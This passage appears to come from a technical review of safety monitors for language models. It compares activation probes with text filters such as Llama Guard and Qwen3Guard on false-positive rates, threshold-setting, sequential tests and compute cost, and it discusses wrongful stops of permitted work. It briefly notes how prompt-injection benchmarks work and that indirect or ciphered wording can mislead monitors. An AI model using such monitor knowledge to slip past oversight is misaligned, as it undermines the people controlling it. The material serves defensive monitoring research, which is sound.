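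Some papers report detection at a false-positive rate that the researchers chose rather than measured. He and colleagues give the share of harmful exchanges caught at a false-positive rate of 1%, and Schwarz points out that they set this rate on the harmless examples in each test. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the same threshold would cause on other text.

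### How many harmless examples a test needs

Even with the right kind of text, a small test can't establish that the false-positive rate is low. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless exchanges is (1 − p)ⁿ. A monitor that wrongly stops 7.1% of harmless answers, or about one in 14, therefore has about a 2.5% chance of raising no false alarms in 50 exchanges.

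The Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a range for a proportion, gives this upper limit when there are no false alarms:

z² / (n + z²)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Someone who wants only an upper limit can put the whole 5% at the upper end, which gives a slightly lower figure of about 3/n.

| Harmless exchanges, none flagged | Upper limit, Wilson 95% | Upper limit, one-sided 95% |
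|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 0.30% |
| 6,000 | 0.064% | 0.050% |
| 7,700 | 0.050% | 0.039% |

Schwarz's results of 0 false alarms on 250 XSTest prompts are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5% (the upper Wilson limit), which is 30 times Anthropic's flag rate. HERALD also had no false alarms on MT-Bench, but if the test used the standard 80 questions, the same limit is 4.6%.

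To show that a false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, a researcher needs about 6,000 harmless exchanges with no flags, or about 7,700 by the stricter Wilson standard. If there is one false alarm, the 6,000 rises to about 9,500. The monitor's true rate also has to be well below 0.05% for it to have a good chance of passing. A monitor with a true rate of 0.01% would have only a 55% chance of flagging none of the 6,000 exchanges.

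These calculations assume that the exchanges are independent and come from the traffic of interest. Six thousand rewordings of the same hundred questions provide much less information than six thousand different questions. The limits also apply separately to each group of users. Schwarz's 70 same-topic requests fall into ten categories of seven, and if a probe blocked none of the seven in one category, the true blocking rate for that category could still be over 35%.

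Measuring how often harmless answers are stopped requires many labelled exchanges. Live traffic supplies enough exchanges, but they are unlabelled, and labelled benchmarks are usually too small. A developer can combine the two by measuring the flag rate on live traffic, reviewing a sample of the flags, and using labelled sets to look for groups with much higher rates.

### What to report

A credible report of a false-positive rate should state:

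- the number of harmless exchanges and the number flagged, with a confidence interval
- where the exchanges came from, how long they were, and who decided that they were harmless
- separate rates for ordinary chat, alarming wording, legitimate requests on the monitored topics, and long documents
- the threshold, the data used to set it, and the detection rate at that same threshold
- whether the rate is per prompt, per answer or per conversation
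- whether it covers the probe alone or the whole system, and whether it includes the model's own refusals

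## What does a wrongful stop cost, and where should the threshold be set?

A false-positive rate counts every wrongful stop equally, but some delay the user by a few seconds and others ruin a day's work. An operator has to weigh the harm from wrongful stops against the harm from answers the monitor misses, and the balance depends partly on what the system does when the monitor fires.

### What the user loses

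In the mildest case, someone asks a chatbot a harmless question and gets a refusal, or half an answer followed by a refusal. They will probably try again. If the model's wording caused the false alarm, a retry may succeed because the model will probably word its next answer differently. If the topic caused it, the user may have to rephrase the question several times. Attackers also rephrase blocked questions, so wrongful stops can make honest users look suspicious in the logs.

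A wrongful stop does more harm when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, because it can leave the work half finished while nobody is watching. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards on what was then Anthropic's most capable public model, and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. The article doesn't say how many. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026) shows the same problem on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where Fable 5 and its successor scored zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened.

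Agents also read a lot of text that their users didn't write. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the cybersecurity safeguard on Claude Opus 5 checks files, memory, search results and connected tools, and any of these can trigger it. A web page about hacking could therefore interrupt a user whose request had nothing to do with hacking.

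Wrongful stops also happen repeatedly to the same people. Someone who has 20 exchanges a day and faces a false-positive rate of 0.05% gets a wrongful stop about once every 100 days. A biologist who has as many exchanges, but whose questions wrongly trigger the monitor 5% of the time, gets about one a day and will probably stop using the model for work.

Anthropic accepted many wrongful stops when it released Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August 2026 reduced these hand-overs by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly helping patients, students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular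 design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research.

Security staff have a similar problem. Anthropic expects the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 to intervene about 60% less often per session in its coding tool, Claude Code. Part of that drop comes from new rules that allow users to look for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier has become. Anthropic also runs programmes that give vetted security staff and life scientists looser safeguards. This makes sense if harmful requests are rarer among vetted users, since a larger share of the flags on their work would then be mistakes.

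Even after a careful investigation, a company can't always tell whether a stop was wrongful. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, but could not be certain whether the people involved intended harm or were doing legitimate science.

### One million exchanges

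Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90 of those. The number of wrongful stops then depends on the false-positive rate among the other 999,900:

| False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges stopped | Wrongful stops | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The table keeps detection at 90%, but raising a monitor's threshold also costs some detections. Say that going from 1% to 0.05% reduces the number caught from 90 to 60. The operator has spared about 9,500 harmless users and missed 30 more harmful exchanges, or one for every 317 users spared. The stricter threshold is better only if a miss costs less than 317 wrongful stops:

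| | False-positive rate 1%, 90 caught | False-positive rate 0.05%, 60 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful stops | 9,999 | 500 |
| Misses | 10 | 40 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 wrongful stops | 10,999 | 4,500 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 wrongful stops | 19,999 | 40,500 |

The operator has to estimate how harmful a miss is relative to a wrongful stop, and has a reason to underestimate it. Wrongful stops annoy the operator's own customers, while much of the harm from a miss falls on other people.

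### The cost rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single exchange. Let p be the probability that the exchange is harmful, C_false the cost of stopping a harmless answer and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_false, and continuing has an expected cost of p · C_miss. Stopping is cheaper when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_false

which rearranges to

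p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful stop, the system should stop an answer whenever the probability that it is harmful exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore stop an answer even when 998 of every 1,000 answers like it are harmless. When misses are this much worse than wrongful stops, low precision doesn't by itself mean that the threshold is wrong.

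The rule assumes that a stop prevents all of the harm. If the user has already read most of the answer, a stop prevents only a share g of the harm, so g · C_miss replaces C_miss. With g at 10%, the limit rises to 1/101, or about 1%. The rule also compares stopping now with never stopping, but a monitor that runs throughout the answer can wait for more evidence. Waiting is often worthwhile if the next few tokens are unlikely to reveal much harmful content.

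### Why a probe's score is not the p in the rule

The rule needs a calibrated probability, which means that among exchanges with a p of 0.1%, about one in 1,000 is harmful. A probe's score also lies between 0 and 1, but it is rarely calibrated on live traffic.

One reason is that harmful examples are far more common in training data than in use. Suppose half the training examples were harmful and the scores were perfectly calibrated on them. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of harm. In the million exchanges above, the starting odds of harm are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score gives odds of 9 to 9,999, and p is about 0.09%. This is just under the 0.1% limit, so the system should let the answer continue at a score of 0.9 and stop it at 0.91.

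This correction works only if live exchanges of each kind resemble the training examples. The training methods described earlier distort the scores further by giving some tokens far more weight than others. Li and Xue found that their probe's default threshold, a score of 0.5, worked poorly on new data. On 1,000 English answers labelled by people, half of them unsafe, it caught only 35% of the unsafe ones, with a precision of 93%. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 on this set caught 79%, with a precision of 80%. Those figures imply that it also flagged about one in five safe answers, which is too many for a public chatbot. Maximising F1 on a balanced test set doesn't account for how rare unsafe answers are in live traffic or how serious each kind of error is.

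An operator could label live exchanges to estimate how often those with a given score are harmful. But if only 100 in a million are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about one harmful exchange, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Limiting the false-positive rate is usually easier because harmless examples are plentiful. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) aims to choose the threshold with the highest detection rate among those that keep false alarms within a budget. Choosing that budget still implies a judgment about how bad a wrongful stop is compared with a miss, as in the example where the break-even point was 317 wrongful stops per miss.

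### How repeated checks add up

The false-alarm budget has to cover all the checks that could cause what the user would count as one interruption. If each check has an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 0.05% over five checks and about 9.5% over 1,000, using the formula given earlier for long answers.

But checks on neighbouring tokens are not independent, so a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per check implies only that between 0.01% and 10% of harmless answers will be flagged at least once in 1,000 checks. The share is 0.01% if the same answers are flagged at every check, and 10% if no answer is flagged more than once.

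Most monitors probably fall somewhere in between, with false alarms that come in runs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per check, an answer with 1,000 checks gets 0.1 false flags on average. If each affected answer gets 20 false flags, only 0.1/20, or 0.5%, of answers are wrongly stopped, compared with 9.5% if false alarms were independent. A developer who knows only the rate per check can't tell which figure applies, and, as Gao points out, collecting more data on single checks does not help.

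The same problem arises when an agent's task takes many exchanges. With a false-positive rate of 0.05% per exchange and independent errors, a task of 200 exchanges has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrongful stop. If the errors depend on the subject, most tasks will run without interruption, but a security project could be stopped repeatedly.

### Calibrating on the highest score

A simple remedy is to measure false alarms on whole answers. The developer runs the monitor over many complete harmless answers, with its smoothing and trigger rule in place, and records the highest score in each. The developer then sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of these highest scores exceeds it. The highest score already reflects any correlation between tokens, so the developer doesn't have to model that correlation. For an agent, the developer can use the highest score over a whole task instead.

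The sample has to be large enough to show that the limit holds. To be confident at level 1 − δ that at most a share α of harmless answers will trigger the monitor, the developer needs at least

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

harmless answers. For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, Gao calculates a minimum of 59, with the threshold at the highest of the 59 maxima. For a limit of 0.05%, the formula gives about 6,000, the same number as for a test with no false alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, also describe a weaker guarantee, under which the false-alarm rate stays within the limit on average over possible calibration samples. That needs only 1,999 harmless answers for 0.05%, but any particular threshold could exceed the limit.

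Both guarantees assume that live traffic resembles the calibration data. Gao tested this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. The agent attempted each security case ten times, and Gao treated those attempts as one unit. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. For the probe, Gao estimated that a gap that large would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so the calibration and test cases probably differed in some relevant way.

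An overall limit on false alarms also doesn't protect every group of users. At the stricter 5% setting, a text-based monitor raised two false alarms in Gao's test, both in tasks involving the messaging service Slack. That was 14.3% of the harmless Slack cases but 2.7% of all harmless cases. Two alarms are, however, too few to estimate a rate for Slack tasks.

### Sequential tests

A sequential test accumulates evidence over the answer instead of looking for one high score. After t checks it calculates

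M_t = P(s₁, …, s_t | harmful) / P(s₁, …, s_t | harmless)

where s₁ to s_t are the scores so far. M starts at 1 and rises when the scores are more typical of harmful answers. On harmless answers, its expected value never rises above 1, so it behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one pound and plays only fair games. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of ever holding £2,000. In general, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. For a false-alarm limit of 0.05%, the system therefore stops the answer when M reaches 2,000. If each score in turn were twice as likely in a harmful answer, this would take 11 checks, since 2¹¹ is 2,048.

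Statisticians call M an e-process, and the test anytime-valid, because the limit holds however long the answer is and however often the system checks. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) applies such tests to a stream of tokens to detect whether a text contains a hidden statistical mark. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares a conventional test with an anytime-valid one for detecting changes in an automated system that evaluates language models. The conventional test, repeated at the 5% level after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of the streams in two datasets where nothing had changed. The anytime-valid test did so on 3%.

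M is harder to calculate for a probe because each new score must count only for what it adds to the earlier ones. If the system multiplies the ratios as though the scores were independent, one alarming word that affects 16 smoothed scores counts 16 times, and the guarantee fails. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates M with a separate classifier for each step. An estimated M may not obey Ville's inequality, so the method sets the threshold from the highest value of M in each of a set of successful runs. On the task of predicting whether an agent's final answer would be wrong, the paper reports better control of false alarms than with plain thresholds, and earlier stops.

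Schirmer and colleagues got a different result on timing when they compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on two sets of harmful conversations, using scores from text classifiers. The single threshold raised alarms earlier on both sets. It also caught more harmful answers on FineHarm, the dataset used to train the Streaming Content Monitor, but E-valuator caught more on a set of conversations with Anthropic's testers. Early alarms are valuable when the aim is to halt an answer, so the single threshold looks like a sensible first choice. However, the false-alarm limits in a related experiment on mathematics ranged from 5% to 50%, and even 5% is 100 times the flag rate Anthropic reported on live traffic. These tests give little evidence about which method would work better at such a strict limit.

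### Choosing a monitor by its alarms

Developers often pick the monitor with the highest AUROC and set its threshold afterwards. Gao found a case where this would lead them to pick the worse alarm. Gao retrained a probe that predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, so that it would do well at false-positive rates up to 10% instead of at all rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% limit, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a version aimed at a 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the training method, but it does show that an alarm can improve while its AUROC falls.

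AUROC also doesn't measure when the alarm comes. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied probes that predict when a model is about to get stuck repeating itself. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy answers in a validation set ever triggered an alarm. On one model, the AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but in the 256 tokens before the repetition began, the best layer's probe flagged seven times as many tokens as the worst layer's. A rule that only checked whether the answer had reached its maximum length had an almost perfect AUROC, although it could never fire in time. Repetition is not harmful content, but a probe for any failure that starts partway through an answer could also have a high AUROC and fire too late.

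### What to do after a flag

The cost rule extends to actions other than stopping. If an action costs C_act when the exchange is harmless and prevents a share g of the harm otherwise, it is worth taking when

p > C_act / (C_act + g · C_miss)

A milder action has a lower C_act, which allows a lower threshold, but it may also prevent less harm.

| Action | What a harmless user loses | What a harmful user may still get |
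|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | The rest of the answer | Text shown before the stop |
| Rewrite | Possibly some useful detail | Whatever the rewrite leaves in |
| Second check | Usually just a short delay | Any answer that the second check passes |
| Hand-over to a weaker model | The difference in quality | Whatever the weaker model can provide |
| Holding text back during a check | A pause | Text released before the pause |

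Anthropic's current models use hand-overs. When a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 answers instead. Suppose a hand-over is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a hard stop and prevents all the harm. If a miss is still as bad as 1,000 hard stops, the risk above which it is worth stepping in falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, which is the average risk in the example of one million exchanges. It would then be worth handing over any exchange with an above-average risk. This helps explain how Anthropic could treat almost all biology as suspicious without making the product useless for everyone who mentioned it.

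The fallback model has to be safe for the subject. Opus 5 can answer the biology questions that Fable 5 hands over because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. For cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own safeguard. A probe reads its activations on every request, a second model checks whatever the probe flags, and confirmed cases go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A hand-over can still hurt an agent's work because the weaker model may not be able to continue the task. Anthropic says that hand-overs probably lowered Fable's benchmark scores.

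When a second check reviews what the probe flags, a false alarm by the probe does little harm, so Anthropic could let its probe flag far more traffic than the whole system refused. Rewriting a flagged answer also leaves the user with an answer, but it can hide the mistake. Someone who asks about a safe dose of a medicine and gets a vaguer answer than the model first wrote may never learn that a monitor intervened, and so have no reason to ask again or complain.

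Holding text back can be combined with any of these actions. If the service always hides the latest 50 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second, every user waits an extra second, but the decision whether to intervene can draw on 50 tokens the user has not yet seen. For an agent, the system can instead hold back an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, until the check has finished. A short delay matters little, and the action may be impossible to undo.

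## How do probes compare with Llama Guard and other output filters?

An operator who wants to stop harmful answers can train a probe on the model or install a text filter that someone else has trained. In most published tests, the best text filters detect more harm than probes do, but probes need far less compute. Llama Guard scores well below the best filters on several of these tests, so it is less clear how it compares with probes.

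### How a filter reaches its verdict

Qwen3Guard-Gen, Qwen's filter for finished text, writes out its verdict as Llama Guard does. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the filter's input consists of a task description, a safety policy, a list of hazard categories, the conversation and the required output format. Its output gives a verdict, a category and, for an answer, whether the answer refuses the request. Qwen trained versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 1.19 million examples.

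Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for content that some services would allow and others wouldn't. Qwen trained models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, so that some flagged more than others, and labeled content controversial where the models disagreed. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The choice of mode can change the score a lot. On prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 0.689 in strict mode and 0.828 in loose mode. On another dataset, Aegis, its F1 is 0.914 in strict mode and 0.760 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two datasets evidently used different standards for what counts as harmful, so F1 partly measures whether a filter's policy matches the dataset's.

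Qwen's average of 0.900 over seven prompt benchmarks takes the better mode's score on each benchmark. With the same mode throughout, the average is about 0.86, slightly below PolyGuard, a rival filter, at 0.870. The choice of mode matters less on answer benchmarks, where the 4-billion-parameter version averages 0.836 in strict mode alone, ahead of the best rival, WildGuard, at 0.799.

A written verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, therefore have a language model grade a prompt from 0 to 9 and read the probability of every digit instead of only the digit it would write. The average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities, is a maliciousness grade m. A second question, about how benign the prompt is, gives a grade b in the same way. The final score is

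s = 0.5m + 0.5(9 − b)

A prompt with m = 6 and b = 2 scores 6.5. An operator can put the threshold anywhere on this scale.

Rerunning a finished-text filter after every token would be wasteful, because for a 500-token answer it would have to read 1 + 2 + … + 500 = 125,250 tokens. A streaming filter stores its intermediate results and processes only the new token each time. Qwen3Guard-Stream, Qwen's streaming filter, has two small classifiers attached to the final layer of a language model and gives a verdict at every token. *From Judgment to Interference* describes another streaming filter, the Streaming Content Monitor.

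Qwen3Guard-Stream is closely related to a probe, since both use a small classifier that reads activations. But a probe reads the activations of the model that is writing the answer, while Qwen3Guard-Stream uses those of a second model that Qwen trained to recognise harm.

Qwen also put more work into the labels. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes probes from the Chinese company Ant Group, Qwen had models continue each unfinished answer several times and estimated the answer's risk from the share of continuations that turned unsafe. Another model then checked the results. Generating this many continuations takes a lot of compute.

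### A direct test on 1,000 answers

*Stop Early, Spend Less* directly compares a probe with both types of Qwen filter. Shu and colleagues used the 1,000 human-labelled BeaverTails answers on which their probe's default threshold had worked poorly. They fed these answers token by token to the probe and to the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard-Gen and Qwen3Guard-Stream. They did not test Llama Guard.

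Both filters had an F1 of about 0.85. The probe scored lower, both at its default threshold and at the retuned one. Because the set has as many safe answers as unsafe ones, the false-positive rate follows from the precision P and the detection rate R:

false-positive rate = R · (1 − P) / P

| Probe threshold | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | False-positive rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
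| Default | 0.93 | 35% | 0.50 | 2.6% |
| Retuned | 0.80 | 79% | 0.795 | 20% |

The default threshold therefore stops about 13 of the 500 safe answers, and the retuned one about 99.

An F1 of 0.85 doesn't determine a filter's false-positive rate. On this set it could be anything from zero, if the filter catches 74% of unsafe answers, to 35%, if it catches all of them. But the F1 does allow a comparison with the probe at any assumed rate:

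| Assumed false-positive rate | Probe catches | A filter with an F1 of 0.85 would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 35% | 76% |
| 20% | 79% | 89% |

Each filter has only one operating point, so at most one of these rows can describe it. The filter would be clearly better in either case, and by much more at the lower false-positive rate, which is closer to what would be acceptable in a public chatbot.

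The test puts the probe at a disadvantage in several ways. Shu and colleagues trained it on Chinese exchanges, while these answers are in English. In their live tests, the probe's F1 was 0.750 on BeaverTails prompts, about 15 points lower than on the Chinese dataset. Because the probe learned from Qwen3Guard-Gen's verdicts, it is essentially a copy of one of the filters in the comparison that takes less compute to run, and Shu and colleagues did not expect it to do better.

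The threshold, however, favoured the probe, because Shu and colleagues tuned it to maximise F1 on this task but used the filters' ordinary verdicts. The test is good evidence that this probe is less accurate than the filters, but not that a probe trained on English answers with human labels would be.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) suggests that such a probe could do somewhat better. Its neural-network probe, which has 12.6 million parameters and reads an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had an F1 of 0.827 on BeaverTails, with a precision of 0.841 and a detection rate of 81.4%.

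### Llama Guard on the same dataset

Llama Guard 4, the newest version in Qwen's comparison, scores lower on text than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Over seven benchmarks of answers, it averages 0.675, against 0.707 for the older model.

Published scores on BeaverTails give a rough idea of where Llama Guard stands relative to the two probes:

| Detector | Type | F1 | Source of the figure |
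|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text filter | 0.679 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text filter | 0.686 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Llama Guard 2 | Text filter | 0.718 | *Safety Beyond the Interface* |
| Probe on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, retuned | Probe | 0.795 | Shu and colleagues |
| Probe on a Llama model | Probe | 0.827 | *Safety Beyond the Interface* |
| WildGuard | Text filter | 0.844 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
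| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4 billion parameters, strict | Text filter | 0.866 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| MD-Judge | Text filter | 0.867 | *Safety Beyond the Interface* |

Both probes score higher than every version of Llama Guard and lower than the other three filters, but the scores come from more than one experiment. Shu and colleagues used a balanced sample of 1,000 answers, and a different share of unsafe answers would change the F1 even if the detector behaved the same. *Safety Beyond the Interface* takes its BeaverTails scores for other filters from an earlier paper.

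Llama Guard's low F1 may come from missing unsafe answers rather than from raising false alarms. On a balanced set, a filter that catches 52% of unsafe answers and never flags a safe one has an F1 of only 0.68. Llama Guard's threshold may be too high, which an operator could correct, or its list of hazards may leave out things that BeaverTails counts as harmful. When Mishra and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 with probes on prompts at the same false-positive rate, it did about as well as the better probes. Mitra claimed that a probe far outperformed Llama Guard 3 but has since withdrawn the claim.

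### Comparisons at the same false-alarm rate

*Run One, Get Two* has a better-controlled comparison of a probe, Ant Group's SingProbe, with a streaming filter, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream. The researchers set each threshold so that the detector flagged at most 5%, or at most 1%, of 1,703 safe answers, then ran the detectors on 813 unsafe answers whose first unsafe sentence was known. The third detector in the table, ToRA, is the researchers' own method.

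| Detector | Caught at 5% | Caught at 1% | Median delay at 5% | Median delay at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 61.0% | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 48.5% | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% | 5 tokens | 8 tokens |

The filter caught 12 to 13 percentage points more of the unsafe answers than the probe at both settings. At the stricter setting, the probe raised the alarm fewer tokens after the unsafe content began, but it may have missed more of the answers in which harm was hard to recognise. Even the filter missed 39% of unsafe answers at a false-positive rate of 1%, and that false-positive rate is still 20 times the flag rate Anthropic reported on live traffic.

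ToRA is a cross between a probe and an output filter. The model computes its lower 14 layers as usual. A second calculation then runs alongside the normal one through the upper 14 layers, using the same weights plus small trained corrections, and ends in a classifier that produces a safety score instead of a next token. This second calculation doesn't change the answer, and it reuses what the model has stored about earlier tokens instead of processing them again. The corrections and classifier have 2.43 million parameters in total.

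ToRA nearly matched the filter, which suggests that the probe does worse mainly because the activations it reads weren't trained for detecting harm. However, the three detectors also had different training data, which could explain some of the difference. ToRA also learned from Qwen3Guard-Stream where harm begins, and the 813 test answers came from Qwen, so both detectors may have benefited from sharing Qwen's standard for what is unsafe.

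All three detectors monitored a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A larger model probably represents more about the meaning of its text, which would help a probe but not affect a separate filter. Ant Group, which developed SingProbe, reports that it is competitive with separate filters on larger models and stronger in several settings. Most of the filter scores above were also reported by the filters' own developers.

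*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also found that Qwen3Guard was the best detector overall. It had an AUROC of 0.996 on finished answers, and during generation it caught the largest share of harmful answers and usually fired earliest. The best probe caught 91.3% of harmful answers with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Qwen3Guard caught more but also had a higher false-positive rate, so it's unclear from these figures alone which would do better at the same false-positive rate.

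Probes may have an advantage when the harm is implicit. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for conversations in which no single passage looks dangerous. It compares the model's activations with those in safe answers to the same kind of prompt, to check whether they are moving towards an unsafe continuation. The monitor had a higher AUROC than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on both balanced test targets, but AUROC doesn't show whether the advantage holds at a low false-positive rate. The result fits the earlier finding that linear probes did better than standard text embeddings on persuasively framed requests.

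### Delay, memory and compute

Shu and colleagues also measured what each detector adds to the cost of running an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Detector | Added delay | Compute per answer | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | About 0.1 ms | 0.6 GFLOP | 8 MB |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 40–54 ms | 1.3–8 TFLOP (range for both filters) | 14–16 GB (range for both filters) |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 450–600 ms | as above | as above |

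A GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations and a TFLOP is a trillion, so the filters need roughly 2,000 to 13,000 times as much compute as the probe. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token, so 1.3 TFLOP is enough for about 80 tokens and 8 TFLOP for about 500. The higher figure is probably for Qwen3Guard-Gen, which has to read its long instructions along with every answer.

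The 0.1 milliseconds probably covers only the wait after the last token. If the model has to wait for each check, 70 checks on a short answer, at up to 0.6 milliseconds each, could add 42 milliseconds, which would still be hard for a user to notice.

The delay from a streaming filter depends on whether it has its own graphics processor (GPU). Qwen3Guard-Stream had one in Shu and colleagues' test, so it mainly required more equipment rather than more time. In *Run One, Get Two*, the filter shared a GPU with a model of the same size and raised the time per token from about 3.0 to 5.5 milliseconds. Over 500 tokens, that adds 1.3 seconds, compared with about 24 milliseconds for SingProbe.

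These differences matter more when the filter is large relative to the model it monitors. An 8-billion-parameter filter roughly doubles the compute when the monitored model is the same size, but adds only about 2% when that model uses 400 billion parameters for each token. The filter in *When Do Model Internals Help?* needed about 760,000 times as many operations as the best probe. A large company might reasonably ignore that ratio if the filter is still a small part of its total bill, but someone running a small model on a laptop probably couldn't.

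Filters are also getting faster. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small filter that responds up to 16.6 times faster than filters built on large language models. Its average F1 on answers is 0.827, close to the 0.841 of the largest Qwen3Guard-Gen. Cutting the 450 to 600 milliseconds above by the same factor would leave about 27 to 36 milliseconds. The probe would still be faster, but the operator would gain much less from that.

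### Why filters raise fewer false alarms on answers

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard-Gen can judge either the prompt or the answer. The same filter should usually raise fewer false alarms on answers than on prompts, because a prompt often leaves the user's purpose open. A question about how a nerve agent affects the body could come from a medical student or a poisoner. If the model replies by describing symptoms and treatment, a filter that reads the answer can detect that it contains nothing dangerous, while a filter that reads only the prompt has to classify the request without that evidence.

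Suppose 50 of 1,000 harmless prompts look dangerous, but the model's answers to 45 of those are plainly harmless. A filter that flags whatever looks dangerous would wrongly stop 50 exchanges (5%) if it read the prompts, but only 5 (0.5%) if it read the answers. Meta's internal tests also suggested that filtering answers causes fewer false alarms than filtering prompts.

The lower rate comes with a delay, because a filter that checks finished answers has to wait for the whole answer, as Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *HE-Guardrail*.

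A comparison can also be distorted when the probe and the filter read different text. A probe that reads answers has an advantage over a filter that reads only prompts, regardless of how good either one is. The labels also have to match the text being judged. If a test labels prompts and the model refuses a harmful one, an answer filter that correctly passes the refusal is counted as missing harm.

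### What each kind requires from the operator

A company that uses someone else's model through an API (an interface that sends prompts and returns text) normally can't see the activations, so it can install a text filter but not a probe. The company that runs the model can use either, and it can check activations even when it can't read them. Min and colleagues work with encrypted systems in which the server runs the model without seeing the prompt or the answer. The server can still pass the encrypted activations to a detector and use the encrypted result to replace the answer with a refusal.

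Ant Group released versions of SingProbe for 29 open models from ten families, which shows that training a separate probe for each model is manageable on a large scale. The release includes code that connects the probes to SGLang and vLLM, two common programs for running models.

A text filter works with any model, but it can become less accurate when models start to write differently. On a test of reasoning models' chains of thought and answers, Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 0.720 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.593. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen, trained partly on such text, scored 0.840 in strict mode.

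A filter's policy is easier to change than a probe's. An operator can edit Llama Guard's list of hazards, switch Qwen3Guard between its two modes, or rewrite the instructions and graded examples in SelfGrader. A probe's policy is contained in its weights. Moving the threshold makes the probe more or less strict about everything, but it can't make the probe allow questions about drug doses while still stopping questions about explosives. For that, the developer has to relabel the examples, which may take a lot of work, and retrain the probe, which takes little compute.

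Filters usually name the hazard as well. Qwen3Guard has eight categories for answers, such as violence, self-harm and copyright violations, and a ninth, for jailbreaks, that applies only to prompts. The category is useful because a service may want to give a helpline number to a user at risk of suicide but refuse a request for malware. Most probes produce a single score, but SingProbe gives separate scores for seven kinds of harmful request and one for safe requests. For the answer, it gives only one overall safety score, plus an estimate of whether the answer contains made-up information.

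A filter is more independent of the monitored model than a probe is. If a misleading prompt changes how the model represents a request, the probe reads the altered activations, while the filter processes the text with a separate model. But the same wording can mislead both, as Karne found with indirect requests to Gemma. Qwen3Guard is less independent when it monitors a Qwen model, because the Qwen team built it from Qwen3 models and used other Qwen models to label much of its training data, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the model it monitors.

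Reading the model's activations sometimes helps, as with the requests written in cipher that He and colleagues tested, which are unintelligible to a text filter that can't decode them. Researchers have not shown that either kind of monitor can withstand a determined adversary.

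## What is gained by letting a probe screen and a larger classifier decide?

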